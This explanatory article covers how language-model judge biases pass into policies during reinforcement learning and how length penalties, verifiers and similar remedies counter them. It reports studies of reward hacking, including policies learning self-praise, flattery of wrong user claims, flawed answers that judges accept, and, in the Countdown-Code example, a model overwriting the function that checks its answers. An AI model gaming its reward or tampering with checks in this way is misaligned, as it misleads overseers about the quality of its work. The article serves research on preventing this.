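# Reducing judge bias in reinforcement learning: length controls, order swapping, ensembles and verifier gates

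## How does a judge's bias reach the model trained on its scores?

Judge bias is a systematic error in the scores that one language model gives to another's answers. Developers often use these scores in training, adjusting the model so that highly scored answers become more likely. If the judge overrates long answers, the model learns to write longer answers, whether or not they are better. Developers have four main ways to change the scores used in training. They can penalise long answers, show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, combine the scores of several judges, or count the judge's score only when an answer passes a correctness check.

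### The loop and its judges

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Each training step starts with a prompt from a dataset. The policy writes several answers, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The judge scores every answer, and an optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights a little to make the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The next step starts from the updated policy. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes two differences from reinforcement learning in games or robotics. The policy starts as a capable model rather than from scratch, and the reward usually applies to the whole answer rather than to single words.

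*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which a judge's scores changed a model's answers within fifty steps, which cost roughly $12 in judge fees. At each step, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote groups of eight answers, and a version of Google's Gemini graded them against checklists of about seven criteria per prompt. The model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, and still failed some on content and facts. That alone does not prove the judge was biased, since style may be easier to change than knowledge.

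Judges come in several forms. A reward model is a language model retrained to give an answer a single score. It learns from pairs of answers in which the preferred one is labelled. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, fits the scores so that the probability of A beating B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The scores can absorb whatever the labellers systematically favoured. A prompted judge is a general-purpose chat model that scores answers using grading instructions, with no special training. A pairwise judge compares two answers and picks the better one, and the training code turns its choices into numbers, such as the share of comparisons an answer wins.

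A rubric breaks the judgement into weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which a judge marks as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. The judge can mark each criterion separately, after which code adds up the weights of those met and normalises the sum, or it can read the whole list and give one overall score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows negative weights, so that listed faults lower the reward. Each yes or no is still a model's judgement, so the judge's bias enters there. In mathematics and programming, a verifier, usually a rule or a suite of tests, can check whether the answer is correct without relying on a model's judgement.

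### Advantages and the KL penalty

Many current training runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which grades on a curve. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the formula for an answer's advantage, the quantity that drives the update:

advantage = (the answer's score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

If four answers to one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and does not push the middle two either way. Because the advantage applies to the whole answer, the update reinforces the last answer's correct fact, bullet points and cheerful opening together. Over many prompts, chance associations with high scores cancel out, and the model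 increasingly produces the features that regularly accompany them.

Subtracting the group's mean score removes any error common to the whole group, so a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount doesn't change the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can amplify an error that differs between answers. For example, if a judge gives two short answers 0.70 and two equally good long answers 0.71, the short answers get advantages of −1 and the long ones get +1. The advantages would be the same if the long answers had scored 1.20. When nothing else separates the answers, a preference of 0.01 points therefore has the same effect as a preference of 0.5 points.

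Most developers also restrain the policy with a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's, averaged over the answers the new policy writes. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to raise its reward.

### From a score to a changed habit

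This objective has an exact solution. Write π₀ for the starting policy, x for the prompt, y for an answer and R for the judge's score. The best possible policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert derives it by rearranging the objective until it becomes a KL divergence between the policy and the right-hand side. Such a divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical.

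Suppose the policy has two answers to a prompt, equally good and equally likely, and the judge scores the longer one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.25, the longer answer's odds grow by a factor of exp(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4. Its share of the policy's output rises from 50% to 88%, with no gain in quality. A stronger penalty shrinks this effect (at β = 1 the longer answer reaches 62%) but never removes it. It would also limit the shift toward an answer that deserved the extra 0.5 by the same amount, because the formula depends only on the score.

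The same solution tells what happens to any trait over the full range of answers. Let g be a number that measures the trait: the word count, say, or 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if not. Its average under the new policy is the average of g · exp(R/β) under the old policy, divided by Z. Subtract the old average of g, and what remains is the covariance of g with exp(R/β) under the starting policy, again divided by Z. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result (their β is the inverse of the one here). For gentle training, where R/β is small, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, and the expression reduces to

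change in the average of g ≈ Cov₀(g, R) / β

So a trait grows if the starting policy's answers with more of it tend to score higher. In the two-answer example, the covariance is 0.125. At β = 1, the approximation predicts a rise of 12.5 percentage points, close to the exact 12.2. At β = 0.25, it predicts the right direction but overestimates the rise, giving 50 points instead of 38. Shapira and colleagues show that even the direction can be wrong under strong optimisation, because a few rare answers with extreme scores can outweigh the average and reverse the drift.

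The formula also requires the policy's responses to vary in the trait the judge favors. If the starting policy always flatters, or never does, the covariance is zero and the rate of flattery doesn't change. This is part of why some biases show up in policies much later than others.

The formula assumes an ideal optimiser, but real runs stop early, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effective β from prompt to prompt. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a bias's effect better than its size. One test supports the predicted direction. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N, which samples N answers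 and keeps the one the judge scores highest. As N grew, agreement with the error rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This is indirect evidence about training, because best-of-N doesn't train the model. But the model also agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

### Noise and bias

Only systematic errors in a judge's scores can be expected to bias the policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Covariances add, so the drift in a trait such as answer length splits into the same three parts. The drift from true quality is legitimate. If longer answers really are better, the policy should produce them. The drift from the judge's systematic error is the transmitted bias that a mitigation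 should remove. Noise that varies randomly from one judgement to the next, regardless of the answer, has no covariance with any trait. It may favour long answers in one group and short ones in the next, but it adds no drift on average.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores doesn't reduce its error. If that error correlates with a trait that the policy controls, the policy can learn to exploit it.

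Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic checker errors on long sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer and errors can be introduced deliberately. When they flipped verdicts at random, at moderate rates, two small models learned more slowly but ended with accuracy close to that of a run with an intact checker. When they made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, report that accuracy in this case was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an intact checker.

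Random errors can still reduce how much a model improves. Suppose a yes-or-no checker wrongly accepts a fraction a of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi explain that the average reward gap between right and wrong answers then shrinks to 1 − a − b of its true size. If both error rates are 20%, the gap is 60% of its true size. In the formula for the best policy, multiplying every reward by 0.6 has the same effect as raising β by two thirds, so the policy stays closer to its starting point and improves less. This fits Gupta and Joshi's finding that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget.

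Random errors in the rewards don't train the policy toward any particular bad behavior, but they can still lower its performance, and the size of the drop varies widely. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

### The common biases, and a test for remedies

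Five biases recur in the research on judges:

- Length: a longer answer outscores a shorter one of equal quality.
- Confidence: an answer that sounds sure outscores one that admits doubt, even where doubt is warranted.
- Flattery, or sycophancy: agreeing with the user outscores correcting the user. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which validated a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet.
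- Style: particular words, layouts or phrases raise the score, including sentences in which the answer praises itself.
- Position: a pairwise judge favours whichever answer stands in a certain place, first or second.

Unlike the other biases, position bias depends on the order in which the judge sees the answers, not on their text. A policy cannot control whether its answer appears first, so the effect of position bias on training depends on how the code orders the pairs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the weaknesses of feedback from AI judges, along with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output.

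A remedy for any of these biases has to reduce the bias in the trained policy's answers without shifting it to another trait, and real quality has to hold as training continues. For example, once longer answers no longer score higher, training may make the policy sound more confident instead. These criteria follow the framework in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which tracks the targeted trait, the other unwanted traits and the true reward.

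All three measurements should be made on the trained policy's own answers. The covariance that drives drift depends on which answers a policy writes, so a judge can show no preference for length on a benchmark's stored answers and still reward length among the answers a particular policy samples. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a failed one, even for an evaluator who knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They also surveyed 30 published works on mitigation and found none that reported enough to establish success. Twelve showed that the trained policy's quality had improved, but lacked the necessary measurements of what else had changed.

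In reward hacking, the judge's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Real quality can improve for a long time before this happens. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half, using one to supply rewards and the other only to check the results. Gains on the first model carried over to the second until about 150,000 training samples, so an evaluation at 100,000 would have missed the problem. The checking model was also a judge with similar training data and could well have shared some of the first one's biases. Measuring real quality therefore requires evidence from outside the judges, such as problems with known solutions or ratings by people.

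## What decides which bias a model exploits, and how soon?

Reward hacking can start late, so a remedy may look successful only because training stopped too soon. Suppose a policy would begin to exploit its judge at step 150, and a change to the reward delays this until step 350. The change would seem to have solved the problem if training stopped at step 300, but a 500-step run would show that it had only delayed exploitation. To distinguish prevention from delay, researchers need to know the onset, the step at which exploitation begins.

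In ordinary training, it is hard to see when a model starts exploiting a bias, because a judge has several biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Two studies from 2026 make this visible. Wang and colleagues added a bias of known size to a judge's scores and logged it separately. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) relied on the judges' existing flaws, but used mathematics problems where a hidden program could check the answers.

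### Planting a bias of known size

Wang and colleagues' CHERRL set-up uses two judges. One produces the clean score by grading each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The other checks for a single feature, and the training code adds a bonus of 0.5 when this judge finds it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, is trained on the sum with GRPO.

Since the clean score also comes from a model, two of the researchers checked it by hand-grading answers from 24 training steps. Their grades differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

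The four planted biases reward particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part layout. Wang and colleagues tested each separately on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions to follow) and HealthBench (health questions). They defined the onset as the first step at which the sum had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Each condition needs a threshold, so they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

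They also measured how each feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer (a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
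|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm closing phrases | VerInstruct | none seen | – |
| Three-part layout | HealthBench | none seen | – |

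The bonus was the same in every run, so its size can't explain why the last onset came seven times later than the first. The odds ratio is a better explanation, since within each dataset the features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. This fits the covariance formula, because a feature that tends to appear in good answers gains from the clean score as well as the bonus, while self-praise at first gained from the bonus but lost on the clean score. However, there were only six runs, and the two self-praise runs account for much of the pattern.

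Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy in the two runs without hacking rarely produced the feature in that kind of answer, and that it would have found the bonus with more training. They didn't extend the runs, so these biases may have been harmless or may just have taken longer to exploit.

Reducing the bonus delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. When the bonus rewarded particular words on HealthBench, exploitation began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. When it rewarded the three-part layout on VerInstruct, the corresponding steps were 262, 301 and 316. Cutting the bonus by 70% nearly doubled the time to onset in the first case and added about a fifth in the second. Smaller bonuses may still have been exploited partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify a small bonus.

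A bias that appears late can still spread quickly. With the 0.5 bonus, the share of high-scoring HealthBench answers containing the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so a developer who evaluates every 50 steps could miss the whole transition. The layout spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the bonus. Qwen3-4B seems less able to produce the layout. When asked for it outright, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

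Policies that exploited a bonus also performed worse than those trained on the clean score alone. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the starting policy scored 31.7 and clean training raised this to 33.3, while the three policies that had exploited a bonus on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the policies trained with a bonus reached 44.4 for particular words, 43.2 for warm closings and 36.1 for self-praise. Two of those three scores are still above the starting score, so a developer with no clean run for comparison would have seen an improvement. Self-praise was the last bonus to be exploited on both datasets and lowered performance the most on both.

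Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model compares pairs of answers, mostly did not show the damage. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. Wang and colleagues think the comparing model may favor the same habits that the planted bias rewarded.

### Exposure: what the policy writes and what the judge accepts

In CHERRL, the researchers choose the judge's flaw. A real judge has many flaws, and Lyu and colleagues asked which one a policy will exploit first. Their judges are language models that compare the policy's final answer with a reference answer and accept or reject it. Some of these judges also accept certain answers that contain no solution. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of such answers from earlier work.

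Training can reinforce a flawed pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Exposure is the product of these two rates. Multiplied by the number of answers in a training step, it gives the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern can expect per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues used 256 answers per step (32 prompts with eight answers each). A pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time then earns

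256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step.

The judge accepts a second pattern 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only 0.5% of the time, so it earns about 1.2. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as more dangerous, whereas ranking by exposure puts the first one higher.

Both rates can be measured before training. Lyu and colleagues tested each judge on 471 problems and drew 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each set of prompts. They recorded the exposures and then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

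The original policy almost never wrote such answers (19 in 174,760 samples), so the researchers added the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers with some replaced. For each pattern, they replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the correct answers with ones that showed it. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it. The experiment therefore tests the causal effect of frequency, but from an unnatural starting point, since flawed answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data.

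The policy exploited a bias in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. This was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in six of those runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often in two. The 12 runs are not independent, because they share three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs from fresh starting policies, each seeded with just two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose the pairs so that the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

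A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge was right on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original judge it was tuned from. Yet on hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary answers hardly ever contain these patterns, so the accuracy figures don't reflect them.

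### From exposure to onset

The step at which exploitation set in was roughly proportional to one over the exposure. Measuring exposure in rewards per step, the fit that Lyu and colleagues recorded amounts to

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

A pattern probably needs a certain number of rewards before its use rises sharply, so a pattern with twice the exposure reaches that number in about half the time. In the main runs, patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by onset.

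For the pattern that earns 3.1 rewards per step, the fit gives an onset around step 89. If a developer improved the judge so that it accepted the pattern 30% of the time instead of 60%, the exposure would fall to about 1.5 and the predicted onset would move to about step 181. If the policy also wrote the pattern half as often, the onset would move to about step 370, and a 300-step run would end without showing the problem. The predictions are imprecise, with a 90% range from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. For the onset at step 181, the range is about 97 to 338, so that onset could also come after a 300-step run ends.

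The fit may also predict exploitation too early at low exposures, because it uses only runs in which exploitation happened. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited, although according to the formula some could have been before step 300.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the training infrastructure vendor Prime Intellect, describes a simpler experiment that also found that rarity delays exploitation. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using one particular word. A word that appeared in 7.81% of stories at the start reached half of them by step 11. One that started at 0.31% took 45 steps. This 25-fold difference in frequency changed the time only fourfold, much less than if time were inversely proportional to frequency. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, had reached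 47.7% and was still climbing when the run ended at step 100. A developer who had stopped that run early would have seen little sign that the word would later appear in almost half the stories.

### Hard prompts, and the point where slowing becomes prevention

Lyu and colleagues sorted their problems by how many times the original policy solved them in eight attempts. It solved the hard problems once or twice and the easy ones five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard prompts and in none of the 12 on easy prompts, even though some patterns in the easy runs had exposures as high as 9.4.

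GRPO's grading on a curve explains much of this. If the judge accepts a fraction q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but about 0.54 if it is one of six. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted flawed answer got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

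Rejected answers get a negative advantage, so a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's other answers. A pattern with 60% acceptance gains on hard prompts, where the average is about 20%, but loses slightly on easy ones, where the average is slightly above 60%. A better judge can therefore reverse exploitation as well as slow it, because training makes a pattern rarer once the judge accepts it less often than an average answer. One of the judges, xVerify, accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. But where the policy almost never finds a real solution, the average is close to zero, so even rare false acceptances reinforce a pattern.

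The earlier arithmetic needs the same qualification. Halving a pattern's acceptance from 60% to 30% may delay the onset by more than a factor of two, because a pattern with 30% acceptance is only a little better than average on hard prompts. The role of difficulty is also somewhat uncertain, because the hard and easy sets mixed two source collections in different proportions, and Lyu and colleagues didn't train on sets from a single source.

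Some biases spread quickly even on easy prompts. In a second experiment, Prime Intellect added a hidden reward for the word "silver" to a visible score for following formatting rules. The word spread fastest when the policy had to pass every check to earn any visible score, which it almost never did. The hidden reward then reached half of its maximum by step 38. It reached that level by step 47 when only the easiest check counted, which the policy passed from the start, and by step 77 when there were seven checks that the policy could gradually learn.

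The two results probably differ on easy tasks because the flaws are of different kinds. In the mathematics runs, a flawed answer replaces a solution, and on easy prompts it competes with solutions that earn the same reward. "Silver" can be added to an answer that already passes every check, and it is then the only thing that separates one answer from another. Length, flattery and self-praise are more like "silver" in this respect.

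### Blocking one flaw

To see what happens after a developer closes a loophole, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their hard-prompt runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright, and they recorded their predictions in advance. Exploitation still occurred in all four runs. In three, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest remaining exposure, as predicted. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rates were wrong every time.

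Two of these runs blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The same pattern still came first as in the original run, because the policy had been exploiting a different one from the one blocked. The other two runs blocked the pattern that had come first originally, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before another pattern took over, an example of bias substitution. In the run where the prediction failed, the judge accepted the expected pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's answers in general. Because this advantage was so small, the pattern did not become more common, and the policy instead exploited the pattern that ranked third by exposure.

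Even without blocking, a second exploit may follow the first. In six runs a second pattern took off after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. In one two-pattern run, the policy at first wrote one pattern 2.6% of the time, with 69% acceptance, and the other 0.6% of the time, with 86% acceptance. The first took off at step 40. As it filled the groups, the average acceptance rose towards 69%, so only outputs that the judge accepted more often than that could still gain. The second pattern took off at step 170 and had replaced the first by step 300. Stopping the run at step 150 would have revealed only one of the two flaws.

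For the second pattern to take over, the policy must also still write it occasionally. In another run, the policy had already stopped writing the more acceptable pattern, and the first exploit remained.

### Natural flaws, other recipes and longer runs

All of this evidence on exposure comes from 300-step runs of one small policy (1.5 billion parameters), trained without a KL penalty and checked for 14 known patterns. A larger policy might write flawed answers that fit none of these patterns, and an audit limited to known patterns would miss those answers.

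The unseeded control runs showed no exploitation, but 300 steps may have been too few for it to appear. Even if a judge had accepted every flawed answer that the original policy wrote, the exposure would have been below 0.03 rewards per step. The timing formula would then put the start of exploitation beyond step 10,000, though that is far outside the range of the data.

Seeding can also influence which flaw a policy exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares two policies that could cheat by editing files. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, by changing the target number to one it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated only after fine-tuning had seeded the behavior, and it always overwrote the function that checked the answer. The models also differ in size, so seeding may not fully explain the difference.

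The timing formula also assumes a fixed training recipe. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a loophole in the tests and no language model as judge. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited the loophole. Policies that exploited it more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset. With the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt or the order of the prompts shifted the onset. More answers per prompt made it earlier, as exposure would suggest, because the policy had more chances to find the loophole.

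Changing only the order of the prompts could nearly double the time before exploitation began. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of the training process and used it to pick four promising orders. In real runs, exploitation began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary orders of the same problems, although the loophole was just as open.

Chance also affects when exploitation begins. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, their predictions were off by 23.5% on average. If the onset comes 20% later in a single run with a remedy, the remedy may have had no effect.

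## How do length penalties work, and what do they cost?

Length is the easiest of a judge's biases to counter, because code can count the tokens in an answer (the words and word fragments a model writes) without asking another model. A developer can therefore leave the judge as it is and change the reward. The simplest change deducts a fixed amount per token:

reward = judge's score − λ × length

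The covariance formula for gentle training gives the effect. Without the deduction, the drift in length is Cov(length, score)/β. With it, the drift becomes

(Cov(length, score) − λ × Var(length)) / β

A length penalty stops the policy's answers from drifting longer when its rate, λ, equals the slope of the judge's scores on length among those answers. If scores rise by 0.02 for every extra 100 tokens, the matching deduction is 0.02 per 100 tokens. But part of that slope may come from long answers that are better, and the deduction cancels that part too. It also shifts every other trait that correlates with length. For example, caveats take up space, so a length penalty favours answers without them, and in at least one experiment a length penalty made the policy sound more confident.

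### Why answers grow

Answers can grow longer during training because the judge overrates long ones. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B on chat prompts with scores from a public reward model. The trained model's answers on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained models that write out their reasoning before the final answer. On chat prompts, the final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, as one would expect if the judge overrated long answers.

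In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the judge read only the final answers, yet most of the growth in length was in the reasoning. NVIDIA considers this wasteful, because chat prompts rarely need much reasoning, but doesn't regard it as reward hacking, because longer reasoning can lead to a better answer. Even a judge with no length bias could therefore cause this growth, so rebuilding the reward model to ignore length would not stop it.

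Total length doesn't show whether a model is adding useful detail or exploiting the judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), responses grew from about 1,900 tokens to about 4,900 on legal questions, and from about 2,400 to about 4,900 on financial ones, whichever judge supplied the rewards. The paper leaves open which of the two explains the growth.

### A price per token, or a limit

A fixed penalty per token can sharply reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run in which Llama-3.2-1B earned 1 point for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, the average answer had shrunk from 78 to 29 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

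The length penalty also applies to wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the shortest answer gets the same positive advantage however small the penalty weight λ is. On hard problems, where such groups are common, the policy learns to give short wrong answers. Li, Lou and colleagues tried additive penalties of several strengths, and all of them lowered the task reward.

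The right penalty strength also changes during training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness under two penalty designs. Early in training the correlation was negative, so shorter answers were more often right and the penalty mostly removed redundant reasoning. The correlation then weakened, and the same penalty began to remove reasoning that the policy needed. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

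Many developers instead penalise only answers that exceed a limit. In a common version, from the training recipe DAPO, the penalty is zero up to one threshold, rises linearly to 1 at a second, and stays at 1 beyond it. Zeng and colleagues apply this rule to the number of tokens by which the answer exceeds the reasoning, with thresholds of 512 and 2,048. They also penalise answers longer than 1,024 tokens. Together, the two penalties can deduct up to 4 points from the judge's score, which ranges from −5 to 5.

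With these penalties, the reasoning grew along with the answers, and the answers ended up shorter than in a run without the penalties. Zeng and colleagues compared only the lengths in these two runs, so the effect on quality is unknown. A policy can also avoid the first penalty by padding its reasoning. When the researchers trained on chat prompts alone, with the penalties in place, both the reasoning and the answers grew abnormally after about 50 steps, and they stopped the run at about 150. Mixing in mathematics and science problems with known answers kept the growth gradual.

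A fixed length limit lowers scores most on hard problems. Li, Lou and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with training that cut answers off at 4,000 tokens. The limit lowered the score from 87.2 to 86.5 on MATH500, a set of fairly easy problems, and from 41.0 to 32.5 on the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems.

Cutting text off before the judge scores it can also hide excess length. *CoRe* (2026) describes a system that rewrites search queries for a video service. A relevance model scored only the part of each query within a length cap, so text beyond the cap didn't lower the policy's reward. Within the cap, the policy listed several things the user might have meant, because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with the videos. The developers fixed this by multiplying the reward by one factor that shrinks as the query grows past a target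 length and another that applies when the cap cuts the query off.

### Length relative to the group

A difficult question may need 5,000 tokens and an easy one 50, so several methods compare each answer only with others to the same prompt. NVIDIA's control for Nemotron 3 Nano gives each answer a shortness weight:

w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The length adjustment subtracts the group's average weight from each response's weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the judge's score, which runs roughly from 1 to 5. The reasoning and the final answer each get a separate adjustment. If three responses contain 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their scores change by +0.25, 0 and −0.25.

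The scores would change by the same amounts if the lengths were 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002. An older method by Arora and Zanette has a similar weakness because it divides length differences by the group's standard deviation. On easy prompts, a trained policy's answers are all about equally long, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. Li, Lou and colleagues found that this method maintained the AIME 2024 score but reduced the MATH500 score from 87.2 to 76.0 at a low strength and to 60.5 at a higher one. One of these policies, asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, wrote a single garbled line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

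### How a correct answer can lose

A length penalty can also turn training against correct answers. Suppose a group contains three correct answers and one wrong one. Without a penalty they score 1, 1, 1 and 0, and each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58. After a length penalty they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.1. The mean is now 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.39, so the advantages are

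+1.02, +0.76, −0.25 and −1.52

The third answer is right and still scores well above the wrong one, but the update makes it less likely. The policy gradually unlearns the long approach, even if it is the only one that works on some problems.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, identify this as the main reason why length penalties reduce accuracy. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and the penalty reduces the scores of those three to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, so the advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17. They also applied six published penalties to an invented group of ten answers, eight of them correct. Every penalty gave at least one correct answer a negative advantage, and one penalty gave negative advantages to six of the eight correct answers.

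Their remedy, also called DRPO, compares correct answers only with each other. Each gets a positive weight proportional to exp(s/λ), where s is 1 minus the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. Here, a larger λ makes length matter less. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and λ = 0.2, training reinforces both a 2,000-token correct answer and a 4,000-token one, but gives the shorter answer about 3.5 times the weight.

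In tests on mathematics with a seven-billion-parameter model, DRPO halved the average response length, from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens, and lost 2.6% of the accuracy. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut length by 38% and lost 7.1% of the accuracy. Every method lost more accuracy on harder problems. Answers were checked against known solutions in both training and testing, so these figures measure real accuracy, but they don't show how DRPO would work with a biased judge. Li, Chen and colleagues didn't track any trait besides length.

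### Multiplying instead of subtracting

GR3, the method that Li, Lou and colleagues published in March 2026, multiplies the score by a factor that depends on length:

reward = score / (1 + α × length / group's average length)

For mathematics, Li, Lou and colleagues set α to 0.33. An answer of average length then keeps 75% of its score, one twice as long keeps 60%, and a wrong answer scores zero at any length. A wrong answer therefore gains nothing by being short, as it would if the penalty were subtracted. The scores must not be negative, because dividing a negative score brings it closer to zero and would reward bad answers for being long. For chat, they therefore convert the reward model's scores into numbers between 0 and 1.

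GR3 can still discourage correct answers. In a group of 16 answers, eight of them correct, a correct answer's advantage turns negative when it is about five times the average length, provided the others are about equally long. With 15 correct, this happens at about 1.3 times the average. Li, Lou and colleagues prove that no α, however small, prevents this when nearly all the answers are correct. They choose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage, and they leave out groups in which every answer gets the top score.

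They tested GR3 on chat by training two Qwen3 models for 400 steps with the Skywork reward model:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
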